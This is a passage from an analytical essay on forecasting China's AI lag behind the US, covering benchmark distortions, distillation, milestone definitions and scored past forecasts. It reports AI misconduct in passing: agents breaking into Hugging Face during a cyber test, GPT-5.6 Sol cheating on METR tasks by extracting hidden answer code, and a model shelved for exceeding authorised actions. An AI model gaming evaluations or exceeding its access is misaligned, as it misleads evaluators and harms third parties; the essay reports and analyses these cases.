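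The measurements also show different trends. The Decoder noted that CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro suggested a widening gap, while the Artificial Analysis index showed a steady one. UK AISI found that the cyber gap had narrowed. One technology executive told NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* that the gap had gone from ten months to four and would soon vanish. But he compared the top of UK AISI's old range with the bottom of its new one. The midpoints of those ranges fell from eight months to five and a half. A three-point error alone can shift a lag by two and a half months, so that drop is too small to extrapolate from.

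### Benchmark tuning and test conditions

A developer can train a model on material that closely resembles the public benchmarks, or the benchmark questions can get into the training data by accident, which is called contamination. Both raise the score more than the ability. If this inflates the rival's scores more than the leader's, the measured lag is shorter than the real one.

Developers probably tune their models to public benchmarks, which can make a rival look closer to the leading models than it is. On a public benchmark of software repairs, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On a private CAISI benchmark that asks models to rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. DeepSeek's published results put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old, whereas CAISI's tests, some of them private, put it level with one eight months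 old. Tuning may not explain all six months of that difference, because DeepSeek also chose which tests to report. *How far behind are open models*, which compares public and private tests more broadly, finds that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

The research programme SPAR compared 194 scores that developers reported for their own models with independent results. The developers' scores were five percentage points higher on average, and this gap did not differ significantly, in the statistical sense, between American and Chinese companies. If both sides exaggerate equally, their reported scores should still give roughly the right lag between the two countries. But the comparison cannot detect the tuning to public tests that private benchmarks expose, because a model that has practised on a public test will do well on it whoever runs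 the test.

Poor test conditions, by contrast, make the lag look too long. *How far behind are open models* points out that an evaluator who runs a Chinese model through an outside hosting company may get a faulty or weakened version. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were also 5–10% lower when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends. UK AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. To limit this error, CAISI first reproduces some of the developer's results on its own servers, which shows that it has set the model up properly.

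### Distillation

A model can really improve by learning from a better model's answers, so distillation does not distort a score the way tuning does. But distillation makes a rival look more independent than it is when an analyst treats the lag as a measure of how fast the rival could advance on its own.

The American agencies made their accusations of large-scale distillation on 8 September 2026, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 did so much worse on cyberattacks than on other tasks.

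China rejects such accusations, according to Tom's Hardware. Some American observers also doubt that copying explains much of Kimi K3's performance. NDTV reports that they see the model as evidence that Chinese companies no longer simply copy American systems, and that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, called it genuinely capable. A skilled developer can distil another company's model and also improve on it, so the accusations and these assessments can both be right. Even if every accusation is true, an analyst cannot tell from them how many points of a model's score came from copied answers.

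### Selective and delayed release

Companies choose what to publish and when, and they tend to release a model when it compares well with its competitors. A lag measured on release day is therefore usually the shortest it will be until the next release. Kimi K2.6 was five months behind Gemini 3 Pro at release. If no better Chinese model had appeared by 28 May, the lag at that level would have grown to more than six months. The Korea Times reports that Kimi K3 fell from third in the Artificial Analysis ranking in July 2026 to ninth by mid-September, although the model had not changed. Epoch's May estimate avoids this bias by averaging the lag over every day, whereas the British and American institutes usually compare release dates.

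An index can also miss a model that is already public. Epoch's table of May 2026 lists DeepSeek V4 Pro without a score, because Epoch rates only models with enough benchmark results. The measured lag is too long if the missing model is a Chinese one that would have led the field, and too short if it is a leading American one.

### Models that stay inside the company

All these measurements leave out models that only their developers can test. Three events at OpenAI in 2026 show how much can happen without outsiders seeing it.

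In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, during a test of their cyber skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI's incident report says the company realised only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. About 700 agents took part, according to METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. Benchmarks usually measure one model working alone within a fixed budget, so an analyst could not have learned from public scores what hundreds of agents could do together. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face defended itself partly with GLM-5.2.

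In October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, and cautioned that some of the results could contain errors. An analyst could judge the model's best work from the manuscripts, but could not test the model or find out how often it failed. In September Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests. OpenAI could still study the model, but the model did not advance the public frontier.

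Unreleased American models make the measured lag too short. If American companies hold their best models for five months before release and Chinese companies hold theirs for one, a public lag of six months corresponds to a true lag of ten. The delays would cancel out if both sides waited equally long. Nobody outside the companies knows the actual delays, but the American delay may be growing because developers there have begun to withhold models for safety reasons.

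If China has better models that it hasn't released, estimates based on public models will overstate its lag. Moonshot and DeepSeek publish partly to win users and a reputation, but a covert state project would have no reason to. A public model therefore proves that a rival had a capability by the release date, but doesn't show whether the rival had it earlier or already has a better model. An analyst estimating the shortest time China might need to reach a capability should treat the best public Chinese model as the least that China has.

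### If there were nothing to copy

A lag of four to eight months applies to a rival that can use the leader's products, read its research and learn from what the leader shows to be possible. American companies could remove some of these advantages by not releasing their best models, and a treaty could do so by stopping their work. It is unclear whether the rival would still reach the same level a few months later.

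The compute figures suggest it might take longer. Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5, and scored only two points lower, yet Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained it with about an eleventh of the compute. If better methods cut the compute requirement sixfold a year, they would have cut it only 2.3-fold over that time. Distillation could explain much of the rest of the gap, as could unusually good engineering at Moonshot or an error in the figure for GPT-5, which Epoch labels speculative.

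Cyber skills offer a partial test of whether copying is the main reason for the short lag. American companies block many requests for help with attacks, so a Chinese developer can collect fewer useful answers on that subject than on mathematics or ordinary programming. If copying is the main reason, Chinese models should be further behind on cyberattacks than on other things. Kimi K3 fits this prediction, but GLM-5.2 does not, since CAISI put it four months behind on cyber skills and six months behind overall. With only two models and such rough measurements, this is weak evidence either way.

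Two American models from April 2026, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, may provide more evidence. UK AISI saw some of its largest ever jumps in cyber ability in these models, and it warns that the earlier narrowing of the gap does not predict whether open models will make the same jumps. If Chinese developers match them within the usual few months despite the restrictions on cyber requests, copying answers probably matters less than American officials fear.

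Until then, an analyst should not assume that the public lag would hold if the leader stopped or went silent. The follower in Gan's example needed twice as long as its lag to catch a leader that had stopped. That figure depends on assumed inputs, but it is plausible that catching up would take longer than the lag. Chinese developers may already have collected many answers from the models now on sale, so a cut-off would do little to stop them from reaching today's level. It would slow them more at levels that no public model has reached, which are usually the levels that matter for a breakout estimate.

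## Bomb tests, gradual progress and the definition of a milestone

A breakout estimate needs an end point, and the choice of end point determines whether anyone can later check the estimate. Nuclear analysts have often forecast a country's first test explosion. Outsiders can detect a test with instruments even if the country doesn't announce it, and they seldom disagree afterwards about whether it happened.

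The Soviet Union did not announce its first atomic bomb test, on 29 August 1949. Five days later, an American weather plane over the North Pacific collected radioactive dust on its filters. The products of fission decay at different rates, so chemists could work out from the mixture roughly when the explosion had happened. President Truman made the news public on 23 September. Anyone who had seen the CIA's forecast, which gave mid-1953 as the most probable date, could now compare it with the actual date.

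### Ambiguous nuclear cases

India exploded a plutonium device underground in May 1974 and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. It did not test again until 1998, when it declared itself a nuclear-armed state. A forecast of India's first test can therefore be checked against a clear date, 1974, and a forecast of its first declared weapon against 1998. A forecast of its first usable bomb is harder to check, because historians disagree about when between those years India had one. The British judgment of 1969, that India was unlikely to start a weapons programme within five years, was wrong if the 1974 device counts as a weapon, but defensible if the explosion was peaceful, as India claimed.

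Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, though most outside experts believe it has had them since about 1967. Nobody has proved that it ever tested one. In September 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash near the South Atlantic, the pattern produced by a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere. A White House panel concluded that the flash was probably not a nuclear explosion, but many scientists and intelligence officials disagreed, so a forecast of Israel's first test still can't be scored. South Africa built six bombs without a full test and disclosed them in 1993, after it had dismantled them.

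Other states could build a bomb and choose not to. Japan owns tonnes of separated plutonium and has plenty of nuclear engineers, but if it never tries to build a bomb, no event will show whether an estimate that it would need one year or three was correct. A test proves that a state can make a nuclear explosive, but the absence of a test is much weaker evidence that it can't. Analysts who treat the date of the first test as the date of the first bomb will sometimes be wrong by decades.

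### Three AI results that depended on a rule

AI milestones are ambiguous in the same ways, and they leave no physical trace like the radioactive dust from a bomb test. Three results from 2026, all for American models, show how much can depend on a choice about the test.

#### The harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games whose rules and goal the player must work out without instructions. The ARC Prize foundation makes the test, runs the models and scores them by how few actions they need compared with people. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the foundation tested it with two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that controls, among other things, what the model can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write.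 The best score was 99.9% with a second harness, which also keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

OpenAI had already complained about the standard harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), where it argued that a model that loses its reasoning after every move has to work out the game again each time. With the memory settings OpenAI uses in its own products, the score of its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize defends the standard harness as the fairest way to compare companies, and now publishes both scores.

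An analyst comparing a Chinese model with an American one should use scores from the standard harness. To estimate the minimum time a rival needs to reach a milestone, she should use the higher score, because a rival will not handicap its own model. She must not mix the two kinds of score, as many people did in September. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard one. That comparison gave a gain of 92 points, but the like-for-like gain was 55, which is still enormous.

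Even "human level" can mean more than one score on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize says people can solve every game. Its baseline for each level is the median number of actions among players who completed that level, which excludes those who got stuck. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. A forecast that a rival will "reach human level on ARC-AGI-3" could therefore mean a score of about 50% or 100%.

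#### Cheating

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long a person would need for tasks that the AI completes half the time, not how long the AI runs. METR (2026) tried to measure it for GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

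METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40. Counting them as successes raises the figure above 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. Excluding the attempts gives 71 hours, but leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval runs from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

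The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. If horizons doubled every six months, changing the rule on cheating would move a forecast by more than two years, even with no new information about the model. Neither rule is obviously right for a forecast of danger. A model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the task, but breaking into the test is itself a skill that would matter to an official worried about cyberattacks.

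METR chose the rule but would not call any of the three numbers robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the general trend that the model was not far beyond its competitors. It also disclosed that OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but says the review changed none of its conclusions.

#### The word "Critical"

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, has a "Critical" level for cyber skills. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

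On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it said Astra "may meet" the threshold. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it said it believed Astra met it.

OpenAI had gathered more evidence in those 25 days. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a new version of the benchmark from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led tests, Astra also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

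The evidence is impressive, but the threshold doesn't define how many systems count as "many", so OpenAI had to decide whether it had seen enough. OpenAI's plain-language summary also says that Astra works without a person guiding each step, which is a looser condition than "without human intervention". The company wrote the definition, ran the evaluation and announced the result. In 1949 the United States could detect the Soviet test without Soviet help, but nobody outside OpenAI could have tested Astra in August without the company's permission.

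OpenAI declared a model Critical on 1 September, so a question about when it would do so has a clear answer. The date Astra gained the capability is unknown and may be earlier than 7 August. When a rival makes no announcements, an analyst needs to know when it gained a capability.

### Gradual value and sudden thresholds

Imprecise measurements would matter less if nothing important changed at any particular level of capability. AI Frontiers contrasts AI with the all-or-nothing bomb and compares it to electricity and the combustion engine, whose value to a state depended on how well they worked.

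A related argument is that the value of AI comes from adoption. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper based partly on interviews with national security leaders, reports that many of them considered adoption the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, compared an armed force that cannot absorb AI to someone at a feast with his jaw wired shut. If he is right, a country with slightly worse models but better-organised users could gain an advantage over its rivals, and the date on which its best laboratory passes some test would be a poor guide to its power.

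Pruet and colleagues suggest two measures that need no milestone. One is how much model output of a given quality a country can sustain. The other is how long its government would need to get that capacity running after deciding to use the country's computing for a national purpose. An analyst could track both from year to year, much as economists track industrial output.

The opposing argument is that a few capabilities may work like thresholds. AI that can do AI research without people might speed up work on its successor, turning a small lead into a large one. A state whose AI could break into most of an opponent's military and power networks might be able to disable them before the opponent could respond. AI Frontiers concedes that superintelligence could give its creator a lasting advantage, but considers the concept ambiguous and unproven, and points out that AI is already valuable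 before that stage.

Whether AI progress is gradual or sudden also affects the risk of war. In the scenario Pruet and colleagues describe, a country that has fallen permanently behind has little reason to attack its rival's AI projects if the benefits arrive gradually, but much more if it expects the leader to gain a decisive advantage all at once.

Smooth improvement can produce a sudden effect, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps, as in the simulated company network that UK AISI uses, and the attacker gets one try at each. A model that succeeds at 90% of steps completes the whole attack about 3% of the time. At 95% it completes 19% of attacks, and at 99% it completes 72%. The success rate per step would rise steadily, but the network's owner would see attacks go from rarely succeeding to usually succeeding. Pruet and colleagues give a similar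 example from military planning, in which one side can set traps that the other doesn't plan far enough ahead to see.

Models may also cross a threshold in one field without improving in others, which Pruet and colleagues call "spiky" AI. Astra may be an example. TNW reports that in the same weeks that OpenAI rated it Critical, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis gave it 61 points on its broad intelligence index, the same as the model it replaced. An analyst who followed only that index would have seen no progress.

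Evidence could distinguish between the two views, but little of it is public. An AI laboratory could hold its chips and staff constant and record how long each generation of AI takes to find the same improvement, such as halving the compute needed for a given result. A steady fall in that time would favour the gradual view. A sharp fall once AI takes over the last steps done by people, together with a lead that widens without extra chips, would point to a threshold.

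For cyberattacks, testers could run successive models against the same secret set of hardened systems and see whether the share they break into rises gradually or jumps from almost none to most. Even a jump would be decisive only if the leader could exploit it before defenders repaired their systems and before the rival caught up. The advantage may be brief if the same model helps defenders fix flaws within weeks. To test the claim about adoption, researchers could compare countries or armed forces that have similar models but use them to different degrees.

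On present evidence, the threshold view is more convincing for a break-in at one well-defended target than for national power. A break-in either works or fails, and Astra's results show that the odds of success can change a lot from one model to the next. Danzig's objection applies to turning many break-ins into a lasting military advantage, which takes people, plans and practice.

### Two definitions of general AI

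Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work, is the milestone forecasters most often choose and one of the hardest to score. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* points out that people who accept this definition can still argue over which tasks count and which humans set the standard.

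After Astra's release, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed the "AGI era". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. ARC Prize, which had just measured the 99.9%, declined to call the model AGI.

Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, a critical commentary, identifies three standards for AGI at OpenAI. The company's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A contract with Microsoft reportedly tied AGI to $100 billion in profit. The third standard is the personal opinion Brockman gave at the launch. A forecaster who predicted that OpenAI would reach AGI in 2026 could now claim success by that standard, but nobody has published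 evidence that either of the other two has been met.

The forecast date for an AI milestone can change by years depending on how the milestone is defined. In late October 2026, the median forecast on the forecasting website Metaculus was 3 September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI system and 8 November 2030, more than three years later, for the first "general" one.

Both questions have detailed criteria. To count as weakly general, a single system must convince judges in conversation that it is human, in a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest. It must also score 90% on a test of common-sense language puzzles, do as well as the top quarter of students on the math section of an American college entrance exam, and explore all 24 rooms of the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play. The second question has harder criteria,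 which Manifold's prediction market *When will the first general AI system be devised* borrows. The system must pass a tougher Turing test, score highly on general knowledge and programming, and assemble a model car from its parts.

An older version of the easier question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, has the same four requirements but calls a system that meets them an artificial general intelligence, without the qualifier "weakly", which came later. A reader who compared forecasts of "AGI" by title alone could mistake this change of label for a change in forecasters' opinions.

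The median forecast for weakly general AI has also moved earlier. It was 23 June 2028 in a copy of the site from June 2026, and more than nine months earlier by October. The forecasters' range in October began on 23 September 2026, which had already passed. A past date is possible because the question uses the date when someone first described the successful system in public, even if the judges accept it later. Some forecasters may think that a system already qualifies. Others may doubt that anyone will put one system through all four tests, particularly as the Loebner contest no longer takes place, so the median partly depends on when forecasters expect someone to run the tests.

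On another Metaculus question, the median forecast is that the first superintelligence will appear 28 months after weakly general AI. Counting from September 2027, that puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for "general" AI. Medians of separate questions don't add up exactly, and far fewer people answered this one, but the result still suggests that forecasters do not have a single sequence of milestones in mind.

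For a forecast about China, the choice between these definitions matters more than the exact lag. If a Chinese company trails by six months, its AI becomes weakly general in March 2028 and general in May 2031. Measurements of the lag in 2026 mostly fell between four and eight months, so a more precise figure would move either date by a couple of months, while switching definitions moves the date by more than three years.

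### Writing a milestone that others can score

Some AI forecasting questions already have outcomes as clear as a bomb test. Good Judgment Open, another forecasting site, asked which organisation's model would rank first on LMArena's public text leaderboard on 13 November 2026. It specified the column to read, the time of day and two tie-breakers, so anyone could score the answer. But the ranking reflects which chatbot users prefer and gives little evidence of what a rival could do with AI in a conflict.

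Forecasting questions are harder to word when they are closer to the outcomes that matter. A forecaster writing in Planned Obsolescence (2026) had predicted in January that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer the prediction seemed plainly wrong, but when the forecaster reread it, the case was more ambiguous than expected.

A forecast that "Moonshot reaches AGI by the end of 2027" has all of these problems. The analyst should first ask what the official is worried about. If the official is worried about an AI that breaks into well-defended networks, the analyst can define the milestone using the simulated network on which UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3.

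| Element | Rewritten milestone | Argument it settles in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Test | The 32-step attack on a simulated company network, as used in July 2026 | Whether an easier or harder test would count |
| Conditions | Moonshot's published weights on the assessor's own servers, with 100 million tokens per attempt and no human help; the assessor chooses the harness and describes it | Which harness and budget to use |
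| Success rate | All 32 steps in at least 10 of 20 attempts, with any attempt that exploits a bug in the test counted as a failure | How to treat luck and cheating |
| Assessor | UK AISI or CAISI | Whether the developer's own claim is enough |
| Date | The assessor publishes the result by 31 December 2027 | Whether the model's release or its test sets the date |

The forecast is then that, by 31 December 2027, UK AISI or CAISI will report that a published Moonshot model completed the whole simulated attack in at least 10 of 20 attempts under these conditions. The analyst can assign this a probability. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one attempt in ten, so the outcome is not obvious.

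The number of attempts affects how likely a model is to reach a milestone by luck. If the milestone were at least five successes in ten attempts, a model with a true success rate of 30% would pass about 15% of the time. If it were at least ten in twenty, the same model would pass about 5% of the time.

She also has to say what happens if neither institute tests a Moonshot model. Counting that as a "no" would turn the question into a forecast of the institutes' workload, so it is better to cancel the question. She should also save a copy of the published result in case it is changed later. According to TNW, *Fortune* found that OpenAI had altered five figures in its launch post for Astra after publication, changing one of them from 4.2% to 2% and back.

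The new milestone is much narrower than AGI. It leaves out any model that Moonshot does not release, and a simulated network may be easier to attack than a real one whose staff are watching for intruders. The assessors should keep the network's details secret so that Moonshot cannot tune its models to the test. The analyst could instead have asked when a Moonshot model would match Astra's 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness. That would be just as easy to score, but an official worried about networks would learn very little from it.

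A single pass mark also assumes a threshold that may not exist. She can avoid this by asking for separate dates for 2, 10 and 18 successes in 20 attempts. If the three dates are years apart, the official should prepare for a danger that grows gradually. If they are only a few months apart, he will have little time to react after the first date.

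## Forecasts of China's AI progress checked against events

From 2022 to 2026, officials, researchers and executives made many public claims about how far China's AI lagged behind America's or soon would. Few chose a milestone as exact as a 32-step attack on a named test network, but some gave a number or a date that can be checked against later evidence.

### The reasoning behind the 2022 chip controls

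The American chip controls of October 2022 rested on a forecast about AI. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, described it in a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode, *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*. He said that in 2021 and 2022 officials expected the "scaling laws" to hold, meaning that AI would keep improving as developers used more compute. A country with fewer chips would then have weaker AI.

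Officials also believed they could control the supply. Five companies, all American, Dutch or Japanese, make most of the equipment for advanced chip factories. Because every such factory needs American technology, the US government could claim authority even over chips that foreign companies designed and made. The first Trump administration had used this authority against Huawei in 2020, and the Biden administration extended it to certain types of chip for all of China.

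McGuire says some colleagues were certain about the scaling laws, while he thought them a strong possibility, but all of them considered the controls worthwhile either way. They expected that as the best models needed more chips, China would have to spend more and more just to stay six months behind, though they did not expect it to fall behind at once.

He gave this account more than three years later, and another expert remembers the debate differently. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, said around the end of 2024 in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute* that people discussing the controls in 2022 had not really mentioned the most advanced AI, and that they began to do so in 2023. Officials may have kept their reasoning private, but without a document from 2022, nobody outside government can check how large an effect they expected or when they expected it.

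Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* is more critical. It traces the policy to a belief that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly and would give the first country to build it lasting dominance. McGuire denies that the controls depended on this belief, because he thinks a larger American lead is better in any case.

Sebastian Mallaby, who hosts the podcast, supported the controls in 2022 but now has doubts, because he thinks smuggling and rented foreign chips have undermined them. He believes China trails by three to six months, and argues that a company or an army can take longer than that to put a model to use. He also argues that the controls may have lost the United States China's help in keeping AI from terrorists. McGuire accepts that there are loopholes but thinks the logic still holds. He estimated that Huawei would make at most about 4% as much AI computing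 power as Nvidia in 2026, and said that the quality gap between their best chips would grow from about fivefold to 17-fold in two years.

### Early estimates of the gap

In March 2023 China's science minister, Wang Zhigang, said that "China must wait" for results comparable to ChatGPT's, according to The Nation's *China's Race to Become an AI Superpower*. He gave no date. Three months later, Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) wrote in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* that Chinese researchers had told them the country's language models were at least two or three years behind. They concluded that China trailed by "years, not months".

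Besides chips, they pointed to censorship, heavy regulation and a habit of reworking foreign research, and compared China to a cyclist in the leaders' slipstream. They also warned against crude measures of progress. The Chinese model WuDao 2.0 had impressed journalists because it had ten times as many weights as OpenAI's GPT-3, but it combined several models, which inflated the number.

The estimate of the gap was at least ten months too long, even at its lower figure of two years. Epoch AI later found that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average since 2023, and by 14 months at most. Toner and her co-authors had reminded readers that Americans overestimated Soviet bombers and missiles, but they themselves underestimated China. They were right that China was not about to take the lead, and their point about the slipstream has held up well.

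Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made the same mistake a year later, with more evidence available. He told Bloomberg in May 2024 that the United States was two or three years ahead of China, then told ABC that December that China had caught up remarkably in the previous six months. An official relying on him would have had to revise the expected gap drastically within a year, although the measured lag changed far less.

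Other claims are too broad to score. Jeffrey Ding, one of Toner's co-authors, told the Senate Intelligence Committee in September 2023 that China was far from being a scientific and technological superpower. In his testimony, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (Ding, 2023), he judged countries by how widely they use technology as well as by what they invent. Someone who ranks countries by their best model could disagree with him without disputing any of his facts.

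### DeepSeek

DeepSeek, an AI company that grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, published its V3 model in late December 2024. According to the model's technical report, training took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which Nvidia had adapted to comply with the first American export controls. DeepSeek calculated a cost of $5.576 million by assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour, so the figure did not measure what it had spent on its own chips. DeepSeek noted that the figure also excluded earlier research and experiments.

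On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model built on V3 that reasons at length before it answers. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, which had been released in full the month before. 80,000 Hours recounts that a week after R1's release, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, and the investor Marc Andreessen called R1 AI's Sputnik moment. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) puts the loss for American technology shares at $1 trillion. The famous cost figure was for V3, not R1 as many people thought, and had been public for a month.

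The reported GPU-hours are plausible. V3 uses 37 billion of its weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 40% utilisation, the 2,048 GPUs DeepSeek said it used would need about 47 days for this, while the reported GPU-hours imply 57 days. An analyst who knew how much compute V3 required could have estimated the length of the run fairly well.

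She could also have seen that China had the chips. V3's training run used less than 1% of the roughly 240,000 A800s and H800s that Nvidia had sold there. People were surprised that so little compute could produce such a good model. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) puts the training compute for GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, six times as much as V3's. But if better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance threefold a year, a run of V3's size should have been able to match GPT-4 by the end of 2024. V3 was better than the original GPT-4, so DeepSeek beat that trend, but by much less than the reaction implied.

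People still disagree about how many chips DeepSeek had. Heim said it had reportedly acquired 20,000 A100s before the controls tightened, and perhaps some H800s. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC that he understood it had 50,000 H100s, but offered no proof. SemiAnalysis reached a similar total but thought it included both H100s and the weaker chips Nvidia made for China. McGuire mentioned private speculation that the real cost was about $500 million, roughly 90 times the published figure. These claims concern the whole company, while DeepSeek's published cost covered one training run, so they don't necessarily contradict it.

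McGuire says DeepSeek did not surprise him, but he said this in hindsight. Heim's comments are better evidence because he made them before the panic over R1. He said that the best systems of the time used around 20,000 chips and that China could still obtain that many, but that the gap might widen again when systems needed millions.

Asialink's *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* argues that DeepSeek caused a shock because people believed it had escaped the scaling laws, and that American models have since improved greatly by following those laws. This is a fair answer to anyone who thought compute no longer mattered, but it doesn't settle whether China has too little compute.

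### AI 2027's predictions about China

Kokotajlo and colleagues published their scenario in April 2025, ten weeks after R1. Its companies are fictional, but its figures for China are specific enough to check. They predicted that in mid-2026 the leading Chinese company would be about six months behind. China would have 12% of the world's AI compute, or 3 million H100-equivalents, up from 1.5 million a year earlier.

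Steady growth between those two figures gives 2.1 million at the end of 2025, close to the middle estimate of 2.03 million for chips in China then. Epoch AI's estimate of China's share, about 10%, is also close to the forecast. The forecast was less accurate about Huawei, which Kokotajlo and colleagues expected to make 2 million of its 910C chips in the year to mid-2026. Epoch's estimates imply a little over a million Huawei chips of all kinds. But Epoch considers each chip more powerful than Kokotajlo and colleagues did, so the two errors nearly cancel.

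The forecast of a six-month lag was also about right. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues warned against inferring a one-month gap from the release dates of o1 and R1, because OpenAI had probably had a comparable model for some time before it released o1. Readers who relied on those dates after January 2025 would have expected much closer competition than the 2026 tests showed.

The scenario's political forecast has been less accurate. In it, China begins to nationalise AI research in mid-2026, and a single group of companies soon uses almost half of the country's AI compute. In late November, Gul still described dozens of strong Chinese developers taking turns in the lead. There is no public sign of a merger on that scale, though the government might have arranged some sharing in secret. The scenario also has Chinese spies stealing the weights of a leading American model in February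 2027, a date that has not yet arrived.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) finds that progress on measurable quantities in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. It does not grade the predictions about China separately, and the main ones concern 2026. *AI 2027* therefore overestimated the overall pace of AI progress, though it estimated the gap between the United States and China well. These results are compatible because slower progress in both countries need not change the gap.

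Forecasting China's chip supply also depends partly on forecasting American policy. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that in 2021 Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but the restrictions came in late 2022. Forecasters also could not have used data on factories to predict that Washington would block H20 sales in April 2025, reverse itself in July, and agree in December to allow sales of the much stronger H200.

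### Official assessments and other recent claims

In their March 2025 Annual Threat Assessment, American intelligence agencies judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to replace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. This judgment concerns China's intentions, so it could be correct even if China fails. Jeffrey Kessler's forecast of at most 200,000 Huawei AI chips for 2025 is easier to check, and Epoch's later estimate was far higher.

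80,000 Hours reports that David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months. He used the figure to argue that every month counts, which gave him a reason to prefer a low estimate, but his figure is close to the measurements. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told CNBC in January 2026 that Chinese models might be only months behind.

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, predicted that a Chinese model would take the lead on a major leaderboard. By its last update in mid-2026, none had taken and held first place in LMArena's overall ranking. Kimi K3 did reach first place on LMArena's coding leaderboard that July, according to NDTV. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that in June 2026 Jie Tang of the Chinese company Z.ai predicted that China would have a model as good as Anthropic's Mythos before the end of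 the year.

### The claims and their outcomes

The outcomes in the table are as of early December 2026. "Lag too long" means that the forecaster underestimated China.

| Date | Claim | Main basis | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | American officials, as McGuire recalls: controls will hurt China more as AI needs more compute | Chips | No clear change in the lag | No date or amount to score |
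| March 2023 | Wang: China must wait for results like ChatGPT's | Judgement | True at the time | No date to score |
| June 2023 | Toner, Xiao and Ding: at least two or three years behind | Chinese researchers' opinions | 4 to 14 months since 2023 | Lag too long |
| May 2024 | Schmidt: two or three years behind | Judgement | As above | Lag too long |
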